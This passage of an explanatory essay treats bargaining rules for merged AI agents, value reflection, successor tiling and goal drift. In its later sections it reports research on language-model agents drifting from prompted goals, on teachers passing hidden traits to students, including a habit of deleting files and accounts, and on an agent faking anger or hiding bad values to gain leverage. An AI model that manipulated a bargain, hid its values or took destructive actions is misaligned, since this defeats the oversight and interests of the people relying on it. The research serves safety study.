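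| Nash, recalculated | 6.33 | 5.75 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, recalculated | 6.65 | 5.51 |
| Proportional, equal gains | 6 | 6 |

Fixed weights are by far the worst rule for B. But B also loses a little under Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, even though the new process only added options.

The Nash solution satisfies a condition called independence, which means the choice doesn't change if options other than the chosen one disappear. The choice also moves only slightly when the options change slightly, as Treutlein notes, whereas maximizing a weighted sum of paperclips and thumbtacks can make it jump from (6, 6) to (14, 0) after a slight change. But the Nash solution doesn't guarantee that a founder benefits from new options, or even keeps what it had.

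Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives up independence for a limited guarantee. If new options raise one founder's largest possible gain and leave the other's unchanged, the first founder can't end up with less. Here A's largest gain rises from 2.67 to 4.67 billion, so the rule protects A, and B ends up with less. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* describes Nash's rule as the only one in a standard class that satisfies independence, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's as the only one that satisfies this guarantee, a form of monotonicity. No rule in that class therefore has both properties.

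Treutlein also objects to how the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule treats founders who share a goal. If three founders divide one extra unit of utility and two of them have the same goal, the rule gives that goal half of the unit. The Nash solution gives it two thirds, which Treutlein thinks is fairer. For AIs, this could be a weakness of the Nash solution, because a founder that can copy itself could bargain as two founders and get a larger share.

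The proportional rule gives the strongest guarantee, that no founder ever loses when options are added. But at the table's (6, 6) split, making any more paperclips means making fewer thumbtacks, so the rule must leave the new process unused to protect B, and A gets nothing from a field that could now yield four times as many paperclips. The guarantee also holds only if the disagreement point stays the same. If the founders count what A could have done with the new process in its own half of the South, the disagreement point becomes (7, 4), and even the proportional rule gives B only 4.71 billion thumbtacks.

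In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) extended the idea to groups in which any subset of members can cooperate. They proved that, under some weak conditions, rules of this family are the only ones that never make anyone worse off when options are added.

The proportional rule also lets parties settle a small problem first, treat the result as the disagreement point for a larger one, and end up where they would have if they had bargained over the larger one from the start. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, describes this property as step-by-step negotiation. It would matter to founders who expect to grow in stages. The Nash solution lacks it. If A and B divide 2 units by Nash's rule and later bargain over 100 units with the first split as their disagreement point, B gets about 26 units, instead of the 23 B would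 get by bargaining over the 100 from the start. Founders who used the Nash rule would have a reason to argue about whether the second bargain starts from scratch.

For the founders who share R units, the rules lead to very different results:

| Rule | B's units when R is 2 | B's units when R is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed at 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Equal weights, range rescaled | 0.82 | 20.7 |
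| Nash, recalculated | 0.86 | 23.1 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, recalculated | 0.86 | 27.5 |
| Equal weights, variance rescaled | 0.88 | 31.6 |
| Proportional, with the founding ratio of gains | 0.86 | 91.6 |

Under the proportional rule, B gets almost all of the 100 units because its utility rises so slowly that it needs them to keep pace with A's. A still gains, as the rule guarantees, going from 1.1 units to 8.4, but A would hardly consider the result fair.

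The proportional rule can go so far wrong because it treats the parties' utility numbers as directly comparable. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes a divide at the core of bargaining theory over such comparisons. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule treat the scale of each party's utilities as arbitrary. The equal-gains rule requires utilities that measure something comparable between parties, such as willingness to pay.

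*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a forum post, suggests using money to make that comparison. Alice and Bob share a pile of tokens. Alice can cash each token for pennies, while Bob can cash each for ten million dollars. Without side payments, both scale-free rules split the tokens evenly. Both people do better if Bob cashes all the tokens and pays Alice part of the proceeds, and the price at which she would sell a token shows what it is worth to her. One reader objected that an even split of the money is not obviously fair either, because only Bob can turn the tokens into a fortune.

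Money works as a common unit only if each party values each additional dollar as much as the last. But one more unit of the resource is worth about 0.54 to B when it has 0.855 units, and only about 0.04 when it has 23. A unit that the founders agreed on when they were poor would therefore be worth a different amount to B once they were rich.

### Growth that the founders saw coming

The strength of B's complaint about getting 0.855 units out of 100 depends on what the founders expected when they merged. If they both thought R was equally likely to stay at 2 or rise to 100, they would have bargained over plans that covered both cases, and the Nash solution would have been fixed weights of about 1:20. B would then get both units if R stayed at 2 and about 19 units if it rose.

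If they had thought growth was only 1% likely, the Nash solution would have given B about 1.22 units in either case. B would then get 61% of a total of 2 and just over 1% of a total of 100. The second figure looks as unfair as the one that started this section, but in return for leaving A almost all the gains from the unlikely case, B got 1.22 units in the likely case instead of 0.855. B has a fair complaint only if nobody foresaw the growth, or if the founders foresaw it but didn't account for it when they set the weights.

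When the founders do foresee growth, recalculating the bargain afterwards is worse for both of them than fixing good weights in advance. Take the case where R is equally likely to be 2 or 100. A and B judge each arrangement by what they expect from it at the founding:

| Arrangement | A's expected utility | B's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights of about 1:20 | 40.6 | 2.04 |
| A fresh Nash bargain once R is known | 39.0 | 1.90 |

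Fixed weights let the founders trade across the two cases. B values an extra unit much more when resources are scarce, while A values it the same in both cases, so B can take more when resources are scarce and A can take more when they are plentiful. A fresh bargain in each case rules out this trade.

Oesterheld reached the same conclusion with an example. Agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Tomorrow they will learn which of the two flavours a machine makes. Each agent will then press a button to send a cake to itself or a 20% larger one to the other agent. Today their positions are symmetrical, so equal weights seem natural. But if the machine turns out to make vanilla, equal weights send all the cake to agent 2, and agent 1 does worse than with no deal. Weights of 2:1 in favour of agent 1 would then seem fairer,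 and under them each agent would send its cake to the other.

If they keep equal weights, each agent's expected utility today is 2.2, with an even chance of getting 4.4 or nothing. If they reset the weights tomorrow, each expects 1.8, and without any deal each expects 1.5. Oesterheld concludes that they should commit to equal weights today, even though one of them will certainly lose. This approach is called "updateless" because the agents don't revise the bargain when they learn which of them it favours.

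His argument supports fixed weights only for outcomes the founders had considered possible. Both agents know the cake machine's two possible flavours. But an AI that merges today and later discovers a new source of energy may have given that discovery no probability, in which case neither founder agreed to give up the energy in return for something else. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' fixed starting probabilities don't help either, because they leave out the same discovery. Rachmilevitch mentions contracts that specify a different agreement for each possible set of options, and notes that they may be complicated and costly. Such contracts also can't cover a discovery the founders didn't think to list.

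Founders don't need to imagine a particular discovery to allow for growth in general. They could assign probabilities to the total itself, including totals far beyond anything they could explain, and bargain over weights with those in mind. B has more reason than A to insist on this, because by default A gets everything that the weights don't account for. (Whether B could force a new bargain after the merger is a separate question.)

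The founders could require a new Nash calculation if the total grew larger than any they had considered. Like any planned weight change, this would have to be part of the merged agent's goal from the start. Otherwise the agent would cancel it, because under the old weights the new split of 100 units scores about 29 and the old split about 35.

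## Could reflection change the compromise?

The founders in the examples so far know exactly what they want, but some real founders might not. An AI that learned its values from people might care about honesty, beauty and the welfare of animals without knowing how to rank them, and expect to work that out by thinking. Such an agent has no finished utility function to preserve. If a good argument changes its mind, it may count the change as progress, and it may want to keep its way of reasoning fixed instead.

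Founders like these must choose between each finishing their own reflection before they merge and leaving the reflection to the new agent afterward.

### Reflecting before or after the merger

Suppose A has 60% credence (degree of confidence) that only paperclips matter and 40% credence in principle P, which values leaving alone any planet that has life. B is certain that only thumbtacks matter. As a crude model of reflection, an agent drops any principle in which it has less than 30% credence and divides the freed credence among the others in proportion to the credence they already have. The merger weights A and B equally, so the merged agent starts with the average of their credences.

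| | Paperclips | P | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| B alone | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reflect, then merge | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Merge, then reflect | 37.5% | 0% | 62.5% |

If A reflects first, P passes the test at 40% and enters the merger with a weight of 0.2. If they merge first, P starts at 20% and the merged agent drops it. B's goal also gains 12.5 points, without any argument for making thumbtacks. Had A's credences been 59-41, the merged agent would have dropped both of A's principles and made only thumbtacks. A loses so much because it divides its credence between two principles, while B has all of its credence in one.

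Merging before reflecting can also help a principle survive. Suppose A has 25% credence in it and B has 40%. If they reflected separately first, A would drop the principle, and it would enter the merger at 20%, with support only from B. If they merged first, the merged agent would start with 32.5% credence, the average of the two, and would keep the principle.

Lowering the cut-off for the merged agent doesn't solve the problem. P, which A holds at 40% and B at zero, averages 20% in the merged agent. A principle that both founders hold at 20% also averages 20%, so any cut-off treats the two alike. But if the founders reflect separately, A keeps P and both drop the other principle. To get the same result, the merged agent would have to remember which founder believed what, and the average doesn't contain that information.

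The order of reflection and merging wouldn't matter if reflection halved every agent's credence in P. If A reflected first, its credence would fall from 40% to 20%, and it would contribute 10% to the merged agent. If the agents merged first, the merged agent's credence would fall from 20% to 10%. The order matters when reflection leads agents to reject whole principles, as careful moral thinking often does.

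### Does reflection have one answer?

The best-known account of such thinking is reflective equilibrium. The political philosopher John Rawls coined the term for an idea that goes back to Nelson Goodman. A person starts with judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that explain them, and revises both until they agree. The "wide" version also brings in background theories. As *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes it, the person first filters out judgments made in haste, under duress or from self-interest, and can still revise the rest.

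Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example with three starting judgments:

- A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to save five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
- A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five workers.

The principle "let five die if saving them requires killing someone else" accounts for the judge and pushing cases, but it forbids diverting the trolley. The person can give up the judgment about diverting or look for another principle. Freivogel used a formal model that Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) set out in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. It scores every combination of judgments and principles. In Freivogel's version, 55% of the score depends on how well the principles account for the judgments, 35% on how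 systematic the principles are, and 10% on how close the judgments stay to the original ones. With these weights, the model keeps the principle and gives up the judgment about diverting.

Freivogel ran the model on thousands of small, randomly generated sets of arguments. The model did not always lead to a single result, but it increased agreement between agents with different starting points. He concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one view, but not just any view.

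A merged agent would need a scoring rule like this, and the founders might disagree about it. With a weight of 35% on being systematic and only 10% on staying close to the starting point, an unfinished merged agent might prefer "make small metal stationery" to "make paperclips and thumbtacks" because it is a tidier principle. The rule gives no special protection to the fact that there were two founders.

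*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) reports a more pessimistic result for agents that consider cases one at a time. In its model, a case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a rule is a central case plus a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an agent's intuition about a case conflicts with its rule, the agent can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, or change the limit or the central case.

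A four-feature example shows how two agents that start out agreeing can come to disagree. Both take YYYN as the central case and accept anything that differs from it in at most one feature. Both also feel that NYYY should count, though it differs in two. To include it, one agent moves its central case to YYYY and the other to NYYN, each changing one feature. Both now accept NYYY, but only the first accepts YYNY, which is one feature away from YYYY and three away from NYYN.

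In the simulations, agents tended to diverge even when they started with the same rule. Shared intuitions and similar strategies for handling conflicts limited the divergence but didn't reliably remove it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter had deliberately made it easy for each agent to reach an equilibrium. Their five-feature cases allow 128 non-trivial equilibria, so two agents that picked at random would agree less than 1% of the time.

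Neither model lets the agents talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities agree largely because their members talk, which gives founders some reason to reflect together. But talking could also lead to agreement because one side is more persuasive, and a founder might not consider that a good reason to give up its values.

Reflection may never settle on a stable set of views. *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, a LessWrong comment, points out that a person might have several equilibria, depending on the order in which they hear the arguments, or none, if their views keep changing as they revisit old arguments.

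Some philosophers hope to avoid these problems by appealing to idealized values, meaning what an agent would value if it knew all the facts and had thought about them well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that this gives a single answer. He imagines an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn them into an egoist. The altruist might call this brainwashing beforehand but would say afterwards that the novel had opened their eyes. Whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel is a choice that no further fact seems to settle. The forum post *Whose expected value?* applies the point to beliefs, because we can't say what an ideal agent would expect without specifying how it chooses its starting probabilities.

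Carlsmith adds that when a process changes someone's values, their later approval of it is weak evidence that the change was good. Someone brainwashed into becoming a paperclip maximizer would probably be grateful for it. Similarly, a merged agent's assurance that reflection had improved the compromise would give the founders almost no evidence that it had, because an agent that had gone badly wrong could sincerely say the same.

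### What if all reflective agents converge?

If A and B would eventually want the same thing, the compromise is unnecessary. When U1 and U2 are the same function on the same scale, their weighted sum leads to the same choices whatever weights A and B agreed on. Merging before reflecting would then do no harm, as long as the merged agent kept reflecting.

The best formal support for convergence concerns beliefs. *Change My View?* (2026) summarizes two theorems. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed in 1962 that if two agents follow Bayes' rule, initially assign zero probability to the same events, and see the same endless stream of evidence, their predictions will converge. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that if two agents start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those current probabilities must be equal.

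These theorems help with values that rest on facts. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a man wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no feelings, and he would stop caring if he knew. Two founders who differ only over facts like this might well come to agree. But the theorems don't apply to a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer, which could agree about every fact and still want different things. Beliefs can also diverge. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) notes that agents with different beliefs about what causes what can still disagree when they all have the same evidence.

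*LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* reports a bolder view, that some ways of being are stable attractors and that a "largest coalition" of minds across many possible worlds favours the ethical ones. Those minds might still need a compromise. *how does one tell apart results in ethics and decision* distinguishes agents that share values from agents that merge their preferences in a bargain, though the two can behave alike. If agent A refuses to settle a star system because it values empty space, and agent B refuses because of a deal, only B might change course when the deal ends. A coalition of minds that coordinate seems more like B.

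Carlsmith distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. *Non-convergent reflection* is the claim that agents with slightly different psychologies would endorse at least slightly different values after reflection. *Value fragility* is the claim that when a powerful agent optimizes intensely for one set of values, the result will be nearly worthless by a slightly different set. Either claim could be true without the other, so if reflection doesn't converge, a founder wouldn't necessarily lose nearly everything.

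Suppose B's reflection would have led to thumbtacks that hold up paper, but the merged agent's reflection leads to thumbtacks that look nice. This is non-convergence, and it might be harmless. An agent that made a few boxes of thumbtacks would probably make some that did both. But an agent that turned a whole ore field into the prettiest possible thumbtacks might leave off the points, and B would get nothing it wanted. In that case, the values are fragile. If reflection converges but values are fragile, the danger is stopping reflection too early, while the goal is still slightly wrong.

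Carlsmith doesn't claim to have established either claim, and he thinks milder optimization, or values that start out similar, could leave a good deal of overlap. But the merged agents in this literature are mostly maximizers, and small differences should matter most for them.

### Pressure to settle values early

Dai worries that agents won't get to choose when to stop reflecting. If agents with explicit utility functions can merge easily, then other agents, including humans and AIs that share human values, have an incentive to become that kind of agent, either to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it. Dai expects that many would do so before they understood what their utility functions should be.

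Each agent's decision to hurry could be reasonable. Suppose A's credences are the odds of where its reflection would lead. If A joins a coalition today as a pure paperclip maker, it gets half of the resources, with a 60% chance that this is the right goal. If values are fragile and resources spent on the wrong goal are worth nothing, A expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the total. If A finishes reflecting first, the coalition might have grown and offer it only 25%. In that case, A would do better to join at once, despite the 40% chance of committing to the wrong goal.

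The pressure Dai describes comes from the benefits of joining others, so it could affect an agent even if nobody was exploiting it. The worry therefore doesn't depend on Omohundro's argument that agents will remove their irrationalities because others could exploit them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that arguments of this kind point to some pressure towards expected-utility maximization but don't show that advanced AIs must end up there.

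In the same LessWrong discussion, a reply to Dai suggested that agents can merge easily when others can read their goals, whether or not those goals form a utility function. Strategic marriages could unite countries because the interests of a royal family stood in for the much messier interests of the country. It would likewise be easier for a dictator than for a democracy to trade a country's cooperation for a seat on a council that controlled advanced AI. If this is right, there is pressure towards simple goals, and Dai thinks that AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximizers, would have an advantage.

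Agents may be able to avoid simplifying their goals, since few of them want to and they have a shared interest in agreeing not to compete this way. An agent could also bring a simple instruction to the merger instead of a simple goal. One participant gave the example of keeping humans alive and returning their resources later, which is easy to state and leaves humans free to work out what they want. A founder could similarly ask the merged agent to serve whatever goals the founder would settle on after reflection.

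### Terms the founders could agree in advance

The simplest option is to freeze each agent's present values. P then keeps its weight of 0.2 permanently, and B knows what it has agreed to. But A's 40% reflected its uncertainty, and freezing it treats that uncertainty as a fixed preference. The merged agent will then keep giving part of A's weight to a goal A would have rejected on reflection. That part is three fifths if A would have settled on P, and two fifths if A would have rejected P.

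The founders could instead reserve a protected reflection for each side. The merged agent would work out separately what A and B would each conclude, perhaps by running copies of them, and put the results into the compromise. This keeps P from vanishing in the average, but B would be exposed to A's changes of mind. In the earlier example with 100 tonnes of ore, both founders valued the logarithm of their product and the weights were 60-40, so B got 40 tonnes. If A decides on reflection that it cares about the plain number of tonnes, and the weights stay the same, the agent keeps feeding A until one more tonne for B would add as much:

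0.6 = 0.4 / y

B's amount, y, is then two thirds of a tonne.

A might also reach that conclusion on purpose. One participant in the discussion with Dai described an agent that demands more cake because going without makes it very angry. If the bargain depends on its current utility function, the agent may gain by really becoming that angry. Dai suggested using historical records, such as how each AI was trained, to find out what each side really wanted. The reply was that it is hard to tell from records whether an AI sincerely changed its values or got better at hiding bad ones. Protected reflection has the same difficulty, since sincere reflection is supposed to change values.

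B could avoid both dangers by insisting that A's reflection control a fixed quantity of ore instead of a weight in the sum, but this would give up some of the gain from merging. In the example with two ore fields, giving each side a fixed half of each field would lose the whole gain, unless the two sides started trading again. The founders would also need a deadline for the reflection. Carlsmith asks why an ideal reflection should use ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years and not a hundred copies thinking for a billion, and finds no natural place to stop.

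Finally, the founders could let the merged agent reflect freely on the whole mix. With both sides' evidence and arguments, it might find a goal that each founder would have been glad to discover. It might also drop P, or everything A brought. Miller and colleagues suggested that the agent be allowed to change its goals only when the change is good by both original goals. That condition can't protect founders whose goals are still unsettled, because the change can't be tested against them.

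The two founders can accept different terms. Reflection is worth more to an agent the more it expects to change its mind, and B doesn't expect to change its mind. The agreement could freeze B's term and give A a protected reflection with a deadline and a fixed quantity of ore. Any losses from A's changes of mind would then fall on A, including losses from changes it came to regret.

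## Could the compromise drift as the agent builds successors?

An agent that works towards a goal for thousands of years will have to replace itself many times, as its hardware wears out and it finds better designs. Each replacement is a successor, a new or modified agent that takes over the work. A merged agent wants faithful successors for the same reason that it protects its own goals. It could pass its goals on in three ways:

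- *Exact copying*: it moves its program, including both utility functions and their weights, to new hardware bit by bit.
- *Redesign*: it writes a better program and puts the same goals into it. To do this, it has to understand its goals well enough to state them in the new design.
- *Training*: it trains a new system on examples or rewards until that system behaves as if it had the goals. Companies build present language models in roughly this way.

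Exact copying preserves the agent's goals except when there are physical faults, which the agent can find by comparing copies. But a copy is no smarter than the original, so an agent that wants to improve has to use redesign or training, and both can change its goals. An agent that redesigns itself may misunderstand part of what it wants. A trained system may learn goals that match the intended ones in every training example but differ elsewhere.

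### Trusting a smarter successor

Everitt and colleagues' theorem on goal preservation assumes that the agent knows how each modification would change its later behaviour. An agent can't fully know this about a successor smarter than itself, because if it could predict the successor's every decision, it would be just as smart. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its designers couldn't predict its moves, but they had good reason to believe it was trying to win because they knew how it searched through possible games. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning applied to systems similar to oneself. In their 2015 report *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares asked how an agent could do it reliably when its future versions are far more intelligent.

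In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had studied a strict version of the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent builds agents like itself, which build more like themselves, as one tile follows another across a floor. It acts only after proving, in a fixed system of logic, that the action is good by its goals. If we call the logic T, the problem goes like this:

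1. The merged agent considers building a successor that also reasons in T and also acts only on proofs.
2. The merged agent can't list the successor's future actions. It knows only that the successor will have proved in T that each one is good.
3. To conclude that the actions really will be good, it needs another premise, that whatever T proves is true.
4. It has to prove this premise in T, the only logic it uses.
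5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, blocks the proof. If T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can already prove S. So if T could vouch for all its own proofs, it could prove every statement, including 1 = 2.

The merged agent therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even though it relies on T for all its own actions. It could approve a successor with a weaker logic, because a stronger logic can prove a weaker one sound. The founders could give the first agent a hundred extra layers of logic, each able to prove the ones below it sound, but every successor would have one layer fewer, so the line would end after a hundred successors.

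*Tiling agents*, a reference page on LessWrong, describes the obstacle as arising when trust has to come from formal proof. Later work relaxed that requirement. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an idealized reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own later probabilities. The reasoner would need far too much computation to be built, and trusting a successor's beliefs is only part of trusting its choices. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of personal research notes, examines a recent proof about choices. According to the notes, if an agent slightly misjudges what its future self would choose, the error adds to the final result without growing along the way. The notes add that this doesn't guarantee successful tiling.

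An agent could also just check that its successor follows the same rules and will require them of its own successors, without proving that the rules lead to good actions. This simpler check works for any number of generations, but the successors can then never improve their logic.

Successors could still be faithful to the compromise, but the agent would probably have to accept some risk each time it redesigned itself. If each redesign had a one-in-a-million chance of a serious mistake, a billion redesigns would produce about a thousand mistakes on average. For a 99% chance of avoiding them all, the risk per redesign would have to be about one in 100 billion.

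### How small errors add up

Suppose A and B each own half of both ore fields and merge with equal weights. The merged agent makes both products until the weights pass 75-25, the 3:1 limit. Suppose also that each new generation gets the weights wrong by about 0.1 percentage points.

If the errors are random, they partly cancel. Their standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of generations:

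0.1 × √10,000 = 10 points

If every error favours A, they add up directly.

| Generations | Random errors (standard deviation) | Steady error in A's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 point | 10 points |
| 250 | 1.6 points | 25 points (the 3:1 limit) |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 50 points (B's weight is zero) |
| 10,000 | 10 points | B's weight has long been zero |

If the errors are random, the weights have only about a 2.5% chance of passing 3:1 in either direction within 10,000 generations. But with a steady bias, B loses its thumbtacks after 250 generations. Even a bias of 0.001 points per generation, a hundredth of the random error, adds up to 10 points over 10,000 generations, and no one could detect it by comparing a single successor with its predecessor.

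Goal preservation doesn't correct these errors, because a successor that receives slightly wrong weights will protect the wrong ones. Suppose the agent with 100 tonnes of ore and logarithmic founders starts with weights of 60-40. By its own formula, a slip of 0.1 percentage points is as bad as losing about 200 grams of ore, so it may not bother to prevent one. After 250 slips in A's favour, the weights are 85-15. If each generation judges only the next slip, using its own weights, the estimated losses add up to about 66 kilograms. By the original formula, the total shift is as bad as losing almost 17 tonnes.

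The first agent can foresee that loss, so it has good reason to make every successor compare itself with the founding goal. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for monitoring models that repeatedly improve themselves, similarly measures each version's drift from the initial model, because comparing it only with the previous version could hide a long-term change. In the ore example, if every generation corrected half of its distance from the founding weights, a steady bias of 0.1 points per generation could never move the weights more than 0.2 points away.

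### The case for durability

For this correction to work, the founding goal has to survive. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that it could. They focus mainly on institutions run by advanced AI, which they conclude could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action would interrupt them. Digital storage can hold complex values, error correction can keep the record accurate, and copies in many places can protect it from local disasters.

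Suppose the agent stores its goals in a billion bits and keeps seven copies. Each year, every bit in every copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping, and the agent repairs each bit by majority vote. The vote fails only if at least four copies of the same bit flip in one year, which has a probability of about

35 × (10⁻⁶)⁴ = 3.5 × 10⁻²³

The chance of even one wrong bit in a billion years is then about 1 in 30,000. This estimate assumes that the copies fail independently, so it would not hold if an enemy could reach all seven.

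The blog post *Increasingly bizarre typos?* makes the general point that once errors are rarer than a certain threshold, a moderate amount of extra work nearly eliminates them. It adds that for flexible, human-like thinking, it is unclear what counts as an error. In a stored file, an error is a bit that differs from the other copies. But a trained successor has entirely different internal numbers from its predecessor, so comparing the two bit by bit doesn't show whether their goals are the same.

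An exact record also doesn't settle how to apply the goals to new cases, such as whether a tiny thumbtack counts. Finnveden and colleagues treat interpreting goals as a separate problem from storing them. One remedy is to preserve a working copy of the original agent and ask it about such cases. If the merged agent restarts the copy from the same saved state for every question, the copy can't drift.

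But the copy would know nothing about the thousands of years since its creation, so someone would have to brief it, and the wording of the briefing could influence its answer. The archive also restrains a successor only if that successor still wants to consult it. If training slowly weakens that wish, successors may stop using the archive even if it is perfectly preserved.

### Do present models drift during long tasks?

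Experiments on language models offer some evidence about goals that are trained into a system or given to it in words. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model's system prompt set a goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing carbon emissions, and the model then received news articles and emails that encouraged it to pursue the other goal. The researchers scored drift from 0 (none compared with an undisturbed run) to 1 (the strongest possible).

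When the prompt stated the goal plainly, models told to maximize profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt greatly reduced the drift. In another test, the models pursued profit temporarily and then had to return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the temporary phase lasted more than 90,000 tokens (word pieces), though it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading.

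The pattern of earlier behaviour in the text seemed to affect drift more than the text's length did. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one word piece repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. Most of the correlations in the second test were not statistically significant, so they call that result suggestive.

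In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the same kind of pressure, these models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then gave each one the record of a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, drifting from the goal, and had it take over. The original goal was still in the system prompt, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B followed that record instead. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary goal for 32 rounds, only GPT-5.1 recovered every time. Most of the others invested new money correctly but didn't sell what GPT-4o mini had bought.

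This takeover test resembles a succession more closely than the other tests do. A successor that receives both a stated goal and a long record of its predecessor's behaviour may follow the record, including its mistakes, over the goal. But the effect depends on the setting, and most of the models recovered when they had to rank patients in a simulated emergency room.

Drift may also come through sudden breakdowns rather than through small errors that add up. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Most runs by capable models made a profit, but every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered. The survey also lists context compaction, which means summarizing an agent's history to save space, as a cause of goal drift.

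Models can also stop too early. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents often succeeded at collecting 50 items, but at 100 items they succeeded in only 3 of 9 attempts per condition. This is a failure of persistence and shouldn't be counted as drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that researchers don't yet agree on how to measure drift.

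Arike, Menon and their colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In every test, the goal was an instruction in a prompt. A long conversation wouldn't make a merged agent with an explicit utility function lose its goal, but it might if the agent were built like a language model.

### Traits passed on through training data

Developers often train a new model, the student, on text produced by an existing one, the teacher. The student can pick up traits that don't seem to be in the text, an effect known as subliminal learning. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) instructed a teacher to love a particular animal or person, had it continue lists of random numbers, and trained a student on the lists. In one case, when asked about politicians, a student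 trained on ordinary number lists mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student whose teacher had been told to love Trump mentioned him in about 78%.

The effect varied widely. Some students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal, and the Ministral model hardly changed. A simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than chance.

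Habits of action can spread in the same way. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts whenever it could. They then had it carry out harmless tasks and discarded every record that mentioned deletion. A student model trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs.

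Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they trained a small add-on to the model (a common shortcut called LoRA), but not when they retrained the whole model. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer after full retraining, but in a much smaller model, so the two results may not conflict.

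Tang and colleagues also found that teacher and student don't need the same starting point, but sharing one helps a great deal. Among the students that beat every control, the median gain in preference was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, and 0.8 points when the models had started from different random numbers and read their training data in a different order. More data may make up for some of this difference. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a Qwen teacher was told that it was GPT. After training on 100,000 of the teacher's examples with all such names removed, a student built on Google's Gemma also ranked GPT first as its own identity.

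These results matter for the joint construction that Dai proposed. If A and B build the merged agent by training it, each can inspect the other's training data and still miss a preference hidden there. A hidden preference could also get in by accident at every later generation.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed one harmless trait through ten generations of a 7-billion-parameter model. The trait weakened sharply in the first generation and slowly afterwards. By extrapolation, one measure of it would be 0.51 of the teacher's level after 30 generations and 0.45 after 100, but ten generations are too few to show whether it would eventually reach zero. The sharp first drop suggests that a goal founders pass on only through training data might lose most of its strength at the first succession.

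### Would drift favour one founder?

A and B share the risk of random drift equally. B should worry more about drift in a consistent direction, because it adds up much faster and there are several reasons to expect it.

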